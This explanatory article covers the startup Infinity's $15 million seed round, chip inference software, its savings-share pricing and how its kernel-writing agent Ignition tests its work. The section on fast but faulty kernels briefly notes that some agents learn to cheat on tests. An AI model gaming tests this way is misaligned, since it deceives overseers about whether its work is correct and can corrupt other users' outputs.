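# Infinity's $15 million seed round and its AI agent for writing chip software

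## Why does a new AI chip need so much software before it can run a model?

Infinity is a San Francisco startup, founded in August 2025, whose AI agent writes the software that lets a chip run trained AI models. In July 2026 it raised $15 million in seed funding at a $100 million valuation, according to SiliconANGLE's *Infinity raises $15M to run AI inference on any chipset* (2026).

Inference means running a trained AI model to produce output. An accelerator is a chip built for AI computation, such as Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units), the best-known example. Each accelerator can carry out a fixed set of basic commands, called its instruction set, such as loading numbers, multiplying two blocks of them, and storing the result. No single command can answer a question, so software has to translate the model's work into these commands. Engineers call this software the inference stack,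 and much of it has to be rewritten for each kind of chip.

### One request, step by step

vLLM, a widely used open-source inference engine, is a good example of this stack in use. An inference engine serves a model to many users at once by scheduling their requests and managing memory. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced vLLM. Bornstein, Cui and Raghuram (2026) reported in *Investing in Inferact* that, by January 2026, vLLM was running on more than 400,000 GPUs at any moment and had over 2,000 contributors. They were announcing their investment in a company led by vLLM's maintainers.

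Gordic's *Inside vLLM* describes how the engine handles a text request. The engine splits the prompt into tokens (units of text, often part of a word) and puts the request in a queue. A scheduler picks the requests that will run next and reserves memory for them. In the first phase, prefill, the model processes all the prompt's tokens together and produces a probability for every token that could come next. The engine picks one, a step called sampling. In the second phase, decode, each pass through the model yields one more token. The loop ends when the model produces a stop token or the answer reaches its length limit, and the engine frees the memory.

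Most layers of the model contain an operation called attention, which relates each token to the ones before it. Every token gets three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The chip multiplies the newest token's query with every earlier key, takes the exponential of each result and divides it by the total of the exponentials, which gives shares that add up to 1. The output is the average of the values, weighted by those shares.

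The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change, so the engine stores them for reuse in the KV cache, which gets big. For OPT-13B, a model with 13 billion parameters, Kwon and colleagues calculate 800 KB per token, or 1.6 GB for one request of 2,048 tokens. Earlier engines reserved an unbroken stretch of memory for the longest answer a request might need, and only 20% to 38% of the cache memory held token data. vLLM allocates the cache in small blocks as the answer grows, which let it serve two to four times as many tokens per second as the leading engines of the time.

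A model's operations run as kernels, small programs that each load data, do one job such as a matrix multiplication, and write the result back. A compiler translates a kernel's source code into the chip's instruction set. A runtime allocates memory and launches the kernels, and the inference engine runs on top of it. Engineers also need a profiler to measure where time is spent and a debugger to find out why an answer is wrong. These two tools don't handle users' requests, but it is hard to make progress without them because a faulty kernel often produces garbled text and no error message.

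### Reading the weights takes longer than using them

A chip's arithmetic speed hardly affects how fast a model generates text during decode when it is serving one user.

A model with 8 billion parameters, or weights, takes up 16 GB if each weight is stored at 16 bits (2 bytes). To produce one token, the chip has to move nearly all of that data from external memory to its arithmetic units, because its fast on-chip memory, SRAM, is far too small to hold it. Nvidia lists 80 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 3.35 TB per second for the SXM version of its H100 GPU. Reading the weights once therefore takes 16 ÷ 3,350 of a second, or about 4.8 milliseconds, which limits a single user to about 209 tokens a second.

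The arithmetic takes almost no time by comparison. Each token needs roughly two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, so 16 billion in total. At its theoretical peak, with every arithmetic unit always busy, the H100 could do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. (Nvidia's specification sheet lists 1,979 trillion, but that figure applies only when half the entries in a matrix are zeros in a set pattern.) At that rate, the work for one token takes 0.016 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

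Batching puts them to use. If 32 users are waiting for a token, the chip can read the weights once and apply them to all 32 requests. Each user still gets close to 209 tokens a second, while throughput, the total over all requests, rises to at most about 6,700 tokens a second. On these numbers, the gain continues until roughly 300 requests share each read, when the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. Gordic describes the same curve, in which the time per step stays nearly flat up to a saturation point and then grows with the batch. Real systems do worse than this simple model because the chip must also read a separate KV cache for each user, and batched requests can't share those reads.

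Prefill for a 1,000-token prompt needs the same single read of the weights, which takes 4.8 milliseconds, but it also needs 16 trillion operations, which take 16 milliseconds even at the theoretical peak. Arithmetic speed therefore tends to limit prefill, while memory bandwidth tends to limit decode, so a kernel tuned for one can be a poor choice for the other.

Software techniques can get past the 209-token ceiling. Storing the weights at 8 bits halves the data and doubles the ceiling. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, which can yield more than one token per read of the weights. Both techniques need kernels that a new chip may not have. Much of the skill in writing any kernel also lies in reducing delays from memory access, for example by fetching the next block of numbers while the chip multiplies the current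 one, or by merging two operations into a single kernel so that the intermediate result is never sent to external memory.

### Why a fast kernel stays on its own chip

AMD designed HIP, its programming interface for GPUs, to mirror Nvidia's CUDA, which can make moving code between the two vendors look easy. *Extending the reach of real-space real-time TDDFT* (2026) describes how the developers of Octopus, a program that simulates the behavior of electrons, moved it to AMD hardware. Most HIP functions take the same form as their CUDA counterparts, so the team could port its kernels largely by substituting names. It then added some optimizations specific to AMD.

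Getting a kernel to run fast is harder than getting it to run at all. Hu, Wadsworth and colleagues (2025) found this in *HipKittens* when they tried Nvidia-style designs on AMD GPUs. Fast Nvidia kernels usually split their threads into producers, which fetch data, and consumers, which do the multiplying. AMD's hardware divides its registers, the storage closest to the arithmetic units, in fixed shares, so producers take up registers that they never compute with. On AMD's MI355X, a matrix multiplication with producers reached 1,278 trillion operations a second, while the team's best version without them reached 1,610 trillion.

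Nvidia and AMD chips also arrange data differently. Nvidia's matrix instructions all build on one 16-by-16 pattern that fixes which thread holds which number, so one memory layout scheme works for every size. AMD's instructions have no such common pattern. The order in which threads access shared memory also varies between instructions, and AMD's manual does not document it, so Hu and colleagues had to write a solver to work it out. This helps explain why AMD's fastest kernels come from a handful of experts writing raw assembly.

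A new chip needs new software even when it comes from the same vendor. After the H100 came out, open-source attention kernels took two years to reach its peak performance. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, doubled the speed of matrix multiplication but sped up other units by less. The exponentials inside attention and traffic to shared memory became the bottlenecks, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). The new version of FlashAttention, a widely used family of attention kernels, works around the slow exponentials by approximating them with polynomials instead of waiting for the chip's dedicated exponential unit. Blackwell also comes in two designs. Attention kernels written for the consumer version cannot fully use the data-center version, which has an extra on-chip memory for results, according to *MpFA* (2026).

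Meta ranks advertisements on Nvidia GPUs, AMD GPUs and its own MTIA chips. *KernelEvolve* (2025), a paper by Meta engineers, estimates that an expert needs two to eight weeks to write each platform-specific version of a kernel. A new hardware generation arrives every 12 to 18 months and undoes much of the tuning. The paper presents an AI system for automating this work, so Meta had reason to stress the drawbacks of doing it by hand, but the estimate is consistent with the two-year wait on the H100.

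Portable languages help to a degree. Triton, an open-source language for writing kernels, compiles the same source code for Nvidia, AMD and MTIA chips, and Meta now has over 8,000 Triton kernels, more than it has in CUDA. But portable code can be slower. On AMD hardware, Hu and colleagues measured their own matrix multiplication at up to three times the speed of Triton's.

### MiniMax M3 on an AMD chip

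A new model can require more software work even when the chip stays the same. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, released its M3 model in 2026. In *Minimax m3 support*, a thread on vLLM's forum, a user noted that vLLM had supported the earlier M2 series from the first day because those models used ordinary attention and could run on existing FlashAttention kernels. M3 could not, because it divides the KV cache into blocks of 128 tokens, scores each block for relevance and applies attention only to the highest-scoring ones. This reduces the computation needed to handle its context of up to a million tokens.

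This required new kernels for scoring blocks, selecting them and computing attention over the selected blocks, with separate designs for prefill and decode, according to a post on M3 by vLLM (2026). The scoring has to be very fast, because decode repeats it for every token and a slow scorer would cancel out the time saved by skipping blocks. For M3's 8-bit weights, vLLM uses one set of kernels on Blackwell GPUs and another on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The model also has a separate file for AMD GPUs, because one set of normalization kernels exists only for CUDA, according to vLLM's documentation.

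M3 ran on AMD's MI355X from the start, but slowly. vLLM's *Following the Bottleneck* describes how engineers from AMD and the company Embedded LLM made it faster. With 32 requests at a time, output rose from 109.1 to 342.4 tokens a second per GPU, a factor of 3.14. With 128 requests, it rose by a factor of 2.09. The chip, the model, the 8-bit weight format and the number of GPUs stayed the same, so the whole gain came from software.

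No single change produced most of the speedup. M3 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through a few of many sub-networks, called experts, plus one shared expert that every token uses. The first version computed the shared expert separately. Computing it in the same matrix multiplication as the other experts raised throughput by 30.2% with one request and by 5.6% with 128. The model has 60 layers, so a tiny delay in each layer occurs tens of thousands of times over a 1,000-token answer. These delays matter most with few requests, when there is little other work to overlap with them.

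Another change dealt with a mismatch in memory layout. M3 selects blocks of 128 tokens, while AMD's fast attention kernel works with pages of 16. Copying the data into a new layout would have taken time, so the engineers left it in place and translated each block number into eight page numbers. In a test with 256 simultaneous requests, throughput rose by 5.6% to 6.9%. Some improvements had much less effect on the full system. One kernel got as much as 48.9% faster, but serving as a whole gained only about 3.3% because that kernel took up a small part of the total time.

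Several of the bugs made the model's output wrong, not just slow. AMD's older MI300X uses a variant of 8-bit floating point in which the same bits stand for different values than in other variants. The model scored about 1% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, until the engineers corrected for this in the KV cache, which raised the score to 96%. In another setup, prefill and decode ran on separate GPUs, and the software sent the KV cache from one to the other in the wrong layout. The transfer completed and the throughput looked normal, but the score was about 0.1% and the output was "effectively token salad."

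The engineers also caught a mistake of their own. They had credited part of the gain to a faster method of communication between GPUs, but when they checked the logs, they found that the method was switched on but never ran, because the data packets were too small to trigger it. In the post, they thank 26 people by name for this work, which covered one model on one family of chips. AMD's staff also built support for M3 into the company's own inference engine, ATOM. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling MiniMax-M3 Inference with Distributed Serving and Operator Co-Design* that tuning one kernel was not enough there either, and that they had to adjust number formats, cache layout and attention together.

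All of this happened on a chip from a large company that has been developing GPU software for years. Bornstein and colleagues describe inference as an "m*n" problem, in which many models have to run on many kinds of hardware, and M3 on the MI355X is one of those combinations.

### What Nvidia already has

CUDA is Nvidia's programming platform and set of libraries for its GPUs. Nvidia introduced it in 2006 and released the first version in 2007. Chief executive Jensen Huang marked its twentieth anniversary in a keynote speech, where he spoke of thousands of tools, compilers, frameworks and libraries (Nvidia, *Transcript*, 2026).

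The core of Nvidia's software platform is the CUDA Toolkit, which the company describes as a C++ compiler, a runtime library, GPU-accelerated libraries, and tools for debugging and optimization. The cuBLAS library supplies ready-made kernels for linear algebra, including matrix multiplication. CUDA-GDB is a debugger, Compute Sanitizer checks for faults such as invalid memory access, and the Nsight tools handle profiling. Nvidia keeps extending the platform as its hardware changes. It made CUDA 13.5 ready for production use on Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, and the toolkit now lets developers write kernels in terms of tiles, the small blocks of a matrix that Nvidia's newer chips process at once. Developers who write for CUDA can count on a large audience, because hundreds of millions of GPUs and computing systems run it, according to Huang, as quoted by Computer Weekly.

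Most people who build AI models never write a kernel. They work in PyTorch, an open-source framework for building AI models in the programming language Python. When their code multiplies two matrices, PyTorch looks up the kernel for that operation on the chip in use and launches it. On an Nvidia GPU, that kernel often comes from cuBLAS or another of Nvidia's libraries. The Next Web's *This startup raised $15M to break Nvidia’s tightest grip on AI* says that PyTorch sits on top of CUDA, and links this convenience to Nvidia's estimated 80% share of the market for data-center accelerators. That description is a little too strong, because PyTorch also runs on AMD GPUs and on other chips whose makers have supplied the kernels. But Nvidia hardware already has these kernels, while for a new chip someone has to provide one for each operation.

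A missing kernel can be more damaging than a slow one. Meta's ranking models use over 200 operations just to prepare their input data, and *KernelEvolve* describes how a single missing operation can keep a whole model off a new accelerator. The alternative is to run the missing steps on separate servers with ordinary processors, but for one model that added 10 to 20 milliseconds of network delay, out of a total budget of less than 100 milliseconds.

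A startup's chip starts with much less software than AMD's. The first chip that Infinity worked on publicly was Corsair, an inference accelerator made by the startup d-Matrix. In *Advancing Full-Model AI Inference on Corsair with Infinity* (2026), d-Matrix writes that Corsair has its own instruction set and, unlike a conventional GPU, no established library of model implementations. To run a language model, Corsair needed software for attention, normalization, sampling, communication between its compute units, and keeping the model's state from one token to the next, as well as for fast matrix multiplication.

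## What did Infinity raise, and how does it earn money?

Infinity offers to write this missing software for chipmakers such as d-Matrix. It announced its $15 million seed round on July 20, 2026, in a press release that Barchart ran as *Infinity Raises $15 Million in Seed Funding to Build the Software Layer*. The $100 million valuation is "post-money," meaning it includes the new cash, so the investors valued the company at $85 million without it. If all the money bought new shares, Infinity sold about 15% of itself.

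The release names two venture capital firms, Touring Capital and Principal Venture Partners. The other backers are angel investors, who invest their own money. They include unnamed executives at major chip companies, unnamed researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Nixon. The release does not list OpenAI or Anthropic themselves as investors. The chip executives work in the industry Infinity sells to, but without their names, readers can't tell whether any of them works for a customer.

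Infinity credits Touring with "significant participation" in the round, but *Infinity Raises $15 Million in Seed Round*, an entry on the funding tracker Raising.fi, lists Touring as the lead investor. A lead investor normally negotiates the price and terms that the others accept. Infinity's wording is more likely to be right, since a startup with a lead investor usually says so.

The deal was unusual for Touring. In a release on Venture Capital Access Online, the firm says it focuses on "early growth-stage" companies that sell AI software as a service, usually by subscription. Infinity was at an earlier stage and charges differently. The investment was also small for Touring, which closed a first fund of $330 million in September 2025, as Garfinkle reported in *Touring Capital, founded by ex-M12 and SoftBank investors, closes $330 million* (2025). Even the whole $15 million round would have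 been less than 5% of that fund.

Infinity plans to use the money to develop its AI agent, Ignition, and the research platform behind it, hire more engineers, and work with chip partners. It was hiring some people to get models running on new hardware and others to maintain Infy, its inference library. The Next Web put its staff at 26. If each employee costs $400,000 a year, which is only a guess, the $15 million would last a little under a year and a half without revenue, and less after computing costs.

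### Nixon, AGI House and Omega

Nixon studied applied mathematics at Harvard, graduated in 2015 and joined Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research labs. His work there included calibration, the study of whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right, according to Deep Tech Week's speaker biography, *Jeremy Nixon*. In *Dreamers and Doomers*, he told his interviewer, the physicist Steve Hsu, that he had also published on "meta optimization," where a neural network does the optimizing.

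In 2022 Nixon co-founded AGI House, originally called NeoGenesis, a network of large shared houses in the San Francisco area where AI developers live and hold hackathons. Many founders and important researchers of OpenAI and Anthropic came to its earliest gatherings, according to a May 2026 *New York Times* article quoted in New Savanna's *Building a machine God* (2026). That may be how Infinity, less than a year old, found investors at both labs.

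The same article described Infinity as a startup trying to automate the creation of AI, and the quoted passage didn't mention chips. Nixon similarly told Hsu that AI systems would write code, optimize it automatically and make discoveries that way. Chip software is one use of that idea, and companies already pay engineers to write it.

An earlier use was Omega, a program that invents machine-learning algorithms and scores them. *OMEGA* (Nixon and Singh, 2026) describes how it works. A language model receives a list of known classifiers (programs that sort data into categories) and a list of research principles, and proposes ten changes to each classifier. People can submit ideas too. The model then turns each idea into code. If the code crashes, the model receives the error message and tries again, up to a fixed number of times. If the code runs, Omega tests it on 20 datasets.

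On each dataset, the worst classifier gets 0 and the best gets 1, and a classifier's final score is its average over all 20 datasets. The top one scored 0.947. The random forest in scikit-learn, a standard free library, came eleventh with 0.929. A random forest lets many decision trees vote on the answer. These scores are relative, so the gap does not mean the new classifier was right 1.8 percentage points more often.

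A human came up with the idea for the winner, which uses stacking, a technique from 1992 in which one model learns how to combine the predictions of several others. The AI's own best idea, DirectionalForest, scored 0.935. It multiplies every input by 1, −1 or 0 before building a random forest. The sign changes can't explain the higher score, because a decision tree splits data by checking whether a number is above or below a threshold, and changing the number's sign leaves the same possible splits. Multiplying by 0 removes an input, which can matter. Omega also ranked dozens of candidates on the same 20 datasets, so some of the lead at the top is probably luck.

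Omega is better evidence that AI can write, run and score code in a working loop than that it can come up with many new ideas. That may be enough for Infinity, because a kernel can be worth money without containing a new idea, and its speed is easy to measure.

### The "millions" in revenue

Infinity reports "millions of dollars in ARR" from chip design partnerships. ARR is annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of contracts that a company expects to continue. Infinity published no exact figure, and "millions" covers a wide range. Investors valued the company at 50 times its recurring revenue if that revenue is $2 million, or 12.5 times if it is $8 million.

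Who pays Infinity is also unclear. The announcement named one live partner, d-Matrix, and described other major chip companies as being in "active partnership discussions." A second press release later that summer, Barchart's *Infinity’s Agentic Tools Get AI Chips Inference-Ready in Days*, still named only d-Matrix and gave no revenue figures. Either d-Matrix provides most of Infinity's income or Infinity has paying partners it has not named. The first release also mentions an "Infinity d-Matrix Cloud," which runs models on Corsair and could become another source of income.

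d-Matrix's own prospects have improved since. The Information reported in October 2026 that Nvidia plans to take a stake in the company, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Nvidia Is Funding the Chip Startup Built to Beat It* (2026). The valuation under discussion was about $5 billion, up from $2 billion in November 2025. d-Matrix will also build its next chip, Raptor, into Nvidia's server racks, though Raptor will not ship until the last quarter of 2027. A richer d-Matrix can pay Infinity more, but it can also afford more kernel engineers of its own.

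Infinity's revenue could recur if chipmakers need its help with every important new model. Touring's Samir Kumar argued in the funding announcement that new kinds of models force chip companies into "a constant cycle of keeping their software stacks current." For example, MiniMax M3's new form of attention needed new kernels even on chips that vLLM already supported. But a chipmaker could also take the compilers and debuggers from the first project and do the next one itself, unless the contract prevents that.

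### One fifth of the savings

Infinity takes a share of its customers' savings and charges no upfront license fee. Nixon told SiliconANGLE that Infinity's "optimization agreements" generally give the company about 20% of what a customer saves on additional computing purchases. The two sides agree on a baseline throughput and calculate the savings from the increase over it.

Suppose a customer has $10 million of hardware and needs 34% more capacity. With its old software, the customer would need another $3.4 million of hardware. It can skip that purchase if Infinity's software gets 34% more out of the existing machines, which is the lead over vLLM that Infinity reports from a test on one Nvidia GPU. Infinity then receives 20% of the $3.4 million saved, or $0.68 million, and the customer keeps $2.72 million.

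This appeals to customers who doubt a young company's claims, because they pay nothing if the software brings no gain. Infinity carries the risk, since it has to pay for engineers and computing before it knows whether it will earn a fee.

The fee also depends on how fast the customer is growing. A customer who needs only 10% more capacity avoids $1 million of purchases, so the same software earns Infinity $0.2 million. One who needs no extra capacity avoids no purchases and, on a strict reading of the formula, owes nothing. Valuing the avoided purchases at the old chips' price would overstate the savings, because the customer would probably have bought newer chips, which tend to produce more tokens per dollar.

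### Who sets the baseline?

Nixon's description doesn't specify who sets the baseline or who measures the gain, and both can greatly change the fee. Infinity's announcement compares a single result with two baselines. On Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, Infinity reports increasing speed from about 1,400 tokens a second to more than 20,000 in one day. It also reports beating vLLM by 34%, which puts vLLM at roughly 14,900 tokens a second.

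The table shows the 20% fee for a customer who has $10 million of hardware and needs all the output Infinity's version can deliver. The last two rows show a hypothetical case in which vLLM has become faster while Infinity's software has stayed the same.

| Baseline | Tokens per second | Purchases avoided | Infinity's fee |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Start of Infinity's one-day run | 1,400 | $133 million | $26.6 million |
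| vLLM in Infinity's test | 14,900 | $3.4 million | $0.68 million |
| vLLM, 20% faster | 17,900 | $1.2 million | $0.23 million |
| vLLM, 34% faster | 20,000 | $0 | $0 |

No sensible customer would accept the first row, where the fee is more than twice the value of the hardware, because vLLM is free and already delivers most of the gain. For a chip that vLLM supports well, the fair baseline is the best free software, competently tuned. A customer running an old or badly configured version could easily agree to a lower baseline and pay Infinity for gains that a free update would have brought.

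The contract also has to specify the workload. Throughput depends on the number of simultaneous requests, the length of prompts and answers, and the number format of the weights. One change to M3, for example, gave a 30.2% gain with one request at a time but only 5.6% with 128. On $10 million of hardware, with enough demand to use the extra capacity, Infinity would earn about $0.6 million from the first gain and about $0.11 million from the second.

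Checking the model's answers is just as necessary. One faulty M3 setup had normal throughput while the model's output was nonsense, and a customer would have paid for that output under a contract that counted only tokens. Storing the weights at lower precision can also raise throughput while somewhat reducing quality, so the two sides need to agree on how much quality, if any, Infinity may give up for speed.

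### When free software catches up

A lead over vLLM may not last long, because many people work on making vLLM faster. In January 2026 its maintainers' company, Inferact, raised $150 million in seed funding at a valuation of $800 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *Inferact launches with $150M in funding to commercialize vLLM* (2026). That is ten times what Infinity raised. In a post from August, vLLM (2026) reported 25,000 tokens a second per GPU on Qwen3.5. The model and test differed from Infinity's, so the results can't be compared, but the post shows that the tuning has continued. The M3 speedups on AMD's MI355X were also free to anyone who had the chip.

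How this affects Infinity's income depends on whether the baseline moves. If it's fixed, the customer keeps paying for a 34% gain even after vLLM offers the same speed, and would then have good reason to switch to vLLM or renegotiate. If the baseline follows the latest version of vLLM, the fee shrinks with every improvement in the free software, as in the lower rows of the table, and Infinity has to keep finding new gains to be paid at all. Its agent might find them at low cost. But a customer could use another AI agent on the same kernels, and vLLM's developers can use such agents too.

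It is also unclear how long the customer pays. A share of the savings from one avoided purchase would be a one-time payment, which fits poorly with the word "recurring." A share of the savings on every later purchase would recur, but the longer the arrangement lasts, the harder it is to estimate what the customer would have bought without Infinity, and at what price.

### A chip with no software has no baseline

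The formula has a different problem with new chips, the market that Infinity's announcement emphasizes. If a chip cannot yet run a model, its throughput is zero and there is no percentage gain to calculate. If the customer already uses Nvidia GPUs, the two sides could compare the cost per token on each chip. But part of any saving would come from the new chip's design and price, so they would have to decide how much of it to credit to Infinity's software. They could also compare Infinity's work with what the chipmaker's engineers would have written by hand, but they could only estimate how well that code would have performed.

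A chipmaker wants to sell chips, and d-Matrix's chief executive, Sid Sheth, praised Infinity's approach in the funding announcement for its potential to speed up deployment and "time-to-first-revenue." For a startup with finished chips and few running models, that benefit could be worth far more than a 34% speedup, but it isn't a saving on computing purchases. A royalty on chip sales would fit better, as would a payment for each model that runs correctly or a regular fee for keeping the software up to date.

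Infinity may already charge its chip partners in one of these ways. SiliconANGLE's report connects the 20% share to optimization agreements and the recurring revenue to chip design partnerships, which suggests two kinds of contract. The press release is vaguer, describing Infinity as "capturing a share of the performance gains and cost savings" alongside its chip partners. The published formula works best for companies that run large numbers of established chips, above all Nvidia's, because a baseline exists and the savings are easy to price. On those chips, however, Infinity has to compete with the best free software. It has far less competition on a new chip like Corsair, but the price of its work is much harder to calculate.

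## How does Ignition write software for a chip?

Ignition writes a kernel, tests it, measures its speed on the real chip and uses the measurements to write a better version. Nixon's earlier program, Omega, worked in a similar loop but scored classifiers on their accuracy. Infinity relies on Ignition to keep the cost of finding a speedup low, because it makes money only if that cost is less than its share of the savings.

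### Learning what each instruction costs

A chip's manual lists its instructions, but often not how long each one takes in practice. For Corsair, Infinity built a tool that probes the hardware and produces a model of actual instruction times and memory behavior, according to its second press release on Barchart.

Engineers usually do this with tiny test programs. To time multiplication, one program runs 1,000 multiplications in a row, each using the previous result, and another runs 1,000 independent ones. If the first takes 8,000 clock cycles and the second about 1,000, a multiplication takes eight cycles to finish, but the chip can start a new one every cycle. A kernel that waits for each result would then run at an eighth of the possible speed. Similar tests can time reads from near and distant memory.

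Corsair also has its own instruction set. Language models have trained on a lot of CUDA code but hardly any code for a new chip, so they are likely to make up instructions or misuse real ones. According to SiliconANGLE, Infinity builds decompilers for such chips to translate executable code back into high-level source code. If the chipmaker already has some working programs, a decompiler can turn them into examples for the agent. The agent could also decompile its own kernels to see what the chip will actually execute. But a decompiler only works once someone has found out what the instructions mean, from documentation or by experiment.

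### Write, check, run, measure

Infinity has described Ignition's tools individually, but the order in which an agent would use them is fairly clear. The agent would first run a profiler to find which kernels take up enough of the total time to be worth improving.

The agent then writes a new version of a slow kernel, checks it for memory errors, runs it on test inputs, compares the output with correct results and times it. If the version fails, the agent gets the error and tries again. If it passes and is faster than the old one, it becomes the starting point for the next round. Ignition also records what worked and what failed, for use in later runs.

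Ignition's main advantage over a human engineer may be that it can make more attempts in the same time. If one round took five minutes, Ignition could fit 120 rounds into the 10 hours that Infinity reports for its first fast matrix multiplication on Corsair. An engineer who managed eight rounds a day would need three weeks. Infinity's press releases don't give the actual number of rounds or the cost of a run.

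Ignition can also make bigger changes than tuning one kernel. In March 2026, lukebechtel, a user answering questions for Infinity on Hacker News, described its test against vLLM. He wrote that the system had started without paged attention, vLLM's method of allocating the KV cache in small blocks, and had built its own version after the lack of it became a bottleneck. Kwon and colleagues had published the method in 2023, so the model behind Ignition had probably seen it in training. Applying a known technique when it is needed is still useful, and is much of what kernel engineers do.

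### A kernel that is fast and wrong

An agent that keeps the fastest kernel to pass its tests will also keep a faulty one if the tests miss the fault. (Some agents even learn to cheat on such tests.)

Suppose a kernel has to add two lists of 1,000 numbers on a chip that handles 128 numbers at a time. Seven full blocks of 128 cover 896 numbers, which leaves 104. A correct kernel processes those 104 separately, which takes extra time.

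The agent tries to save that time by rounding up to eight full blocks. The new kernel is faster, and all 1,000 sums are right. But it writes 1,024 results into a space meant for 1,000, so the last 24 overwrite whatever comes next in memory. If that is part of another user's KV cache, that user's answer may turn into nonsense.

Programmers call this clobbering memory, and Nixon told SiliconANGLE that Infinity builds "memory clobber detectors." He didn't explain how they work. Such detectors commonly fill the memory around the output with a known pattern before the kernel runs and check it for changes afterward. In this example, one would find 24 changed entries.

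A bit-for-bit check, which Infinity also uses, compares every bit of a kernel's output with a correct result. It would miss this bug, because the 1,000 sums are right, but would catch a kernel that rounds down to seven blocks and never computes the last 104 sums. If the test list has 1,024 numbers, which fill eight blocks exactly, both faulty kernels work correctly and would pass every check.

### Fitting a model into Corsair's memory

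Corsair can keep a model's weights in SRAM, which avoids slow reads from external memory. But SRAM is scarce, and Corsair divides it into banks spread across a hierarchy of cores, slices, gangs and chiplets. Software has to find a place for every array of numbers. Infinity's compiler, MemoryScope, searches for placements that fit the available space and keep data near the units that use it. It also searches for ways to split the work among those units.

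With 20 arrays and 16 possible places for each, there are about 10²⁴ arrangements, which is too many to try. A compiler has to estimate how well most of them would perform instead of measuring it, and the performance model from the probing stage would be a natural basis for those estimates.

MemoryScope also has to plan when each array needs its space. Suppose a memory bank holds 100 KB and the weights permanently take up 60 KB. Two temporary results of 30 KB each don't both fit in the remaining 40 KB, but they can use the same 30 KB in turn if the model has finished with the first before it computes the second. Infinity and d-Matrix built a system that tracks how long each array is needed, so that the weights stay in place while temporary results share space.

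If the plan gets a lifetime wrong by one step, the second result overwrites the first while another kernel still needs it, and the answer will be wrong even if every kernel is correct on its own. Infinity pairs MemoryScope with a "Graph and Memory Sanitizer," which checks memory use before the code runs on the chip. A check of this kind can find overlapping lifetimes and reject the kernel that writes 1,024 results into space for 1,000.

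Checking a program before it runs has limits, because the program makes some choices while running. MiniMax M3, for example, selects blocks of the KV cache by relevance. A sanitizer could confirm that every block number the kernel might use is valid, but not that the kernel selected the right blocks.

### Tracing a wrong number

Some errors appear only when the whole model runs. Infinity's debugging agent sets breakpoints, which pause the program at chosen places, and inspects memory while the model loads its weights, reads the prompt and generates tokens. If the weights and the first token are correct but the second token is wrong, the fault is probably in the KV cache or a decode kernel.

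The agent can then narrow the search by comparing the model's intermediate results with those of a trusted version. In a model with 32 layers, it could start with the output of layer 16. If that output is correct, the error is in a later layer. Otherwise, it is in one of the first 16. Five comparisons are enough to find the faulty layer.

But two correct programs can produce slightly different numbers, because computers round after each addition. In the standard 16-bit format, 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048, and adding another 1 gives 2,048 again. Adding the two 1s first and then 2,048 gives 2,050. Fast kernels often add numbers in a different order than the trusted version, so bit-for-bit checks work best for kernels that only move data, or when both versions add in the same order. For other kernels, engineers have to allow small differences, and if the differences they allow are too large,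 they will miss real errors.

Infinity used a coarser check in its vLLM test. On Hacker News, a commenter asked why the company didn't compare the probabilities of the output tokens. The user lukebechtel replied but didn't address that point. When another commenter wanted more evidence for the speed claim, he said Infinity had validated its software with MMLU and HellaSwag, two multiple-choice tests for language models. A good score rules out garbled output, but a small numerical error may not change which of four answers the model picks. Nixon mentioned the bit-for-bit checks four months later. Infinity may have added them in the meantime, or it may use them only on individual kernels.

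### What people do

Nixon told SiliconANGLE that "humans decide what tools the AI will build," and Ignition builds them. His example was a memory layout compiler, which describes MemoryScope well. If people decided to build MemoryScope, they had probably worked out that memory placement was a central problem on Corsair and that a search could solve it. That diagnosis takes expertise, even if the expert writes none of the compiler's code.

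Infinity's press releases are less consistent about human involvement. In the funding announcement on Barchart, the company credits "critical human steering and collaborative input throughout the optimization process," but later says Ignition "operates without human kernel engineers." It repeats that phrase in the second release, but also makes the weaker claim that Ignition doesn't require "a large team" of them. These statements are compatible if Infinity's staff guide the agent without writing kernels themselves, but they could mislead readers into thinking that nobody involved needs to know how kernels work. d-Matrix also describes the Corsair project as joint work by the two companies' teams.

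A group at the University of Washington has been more specific about its own kernels. In *SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026*, Kamahori, Gao and colleagues (2026) report that Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 wrote all the kernel code in their three prize-winning entries, and that no human wrote or edited any of it. Yet one of the three won in the "agent-assisted" category, not the "full-agent" one, which suggests that people can contribute a lot to a kernel without writing any of its code.

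Infinity's releases don't include how many people worked on Corsair or how many hours they spent. If all 26 employees had worked on it for all 10 days, the total would be 260 days of work, about one person's working year, not counting d-Matrix's engineers or any preparation. Given Meta's estimate of two to eight weeks per kernel, a year of labor for three complete models would still be fast. But a chipmaker choosing between Infinity and its own engineers would need the actual hours to compare the costs.

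### "Recursive self-improvement"

Infinity calls Ignition an example of recursive self-improvement. The term usually refers to AI systems doing AI research that helps build better AI systems, which can then do better research. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* defines it as the automation of AI research using AI agents. Infinity applies the term to several things, some much less ambitious.

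The best-documented part of Ignition's method is its reuse of notes and tools. According to SiliconANGLE, Ignition records its successes and failures, builds tools that preserve successful techniques, and keeps a representation of the problems it has solved. Baseten, which runs AI models for customers, has built a kernel agent that works similarly. It saves successful optimizations with their test cases and benchmarks, and failures with their causes. Baseten likewise calls this a "self-improvement loop."

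Such a record can save a lot of time, because the agent doesn't have to repeat experiments that failed before. It improves only the information the agent gets, not the model behind it. Notes about Corsair's memory may be of little use on another chip, while a debugger or search method could be easier to adapt. In the second release, Nixon predicts that the tools from the d-Matrix project will speed up future partnerships. Infinity could test this by giving Ignition the same chip with and without its saved tools, but neither release reports such a comparison.

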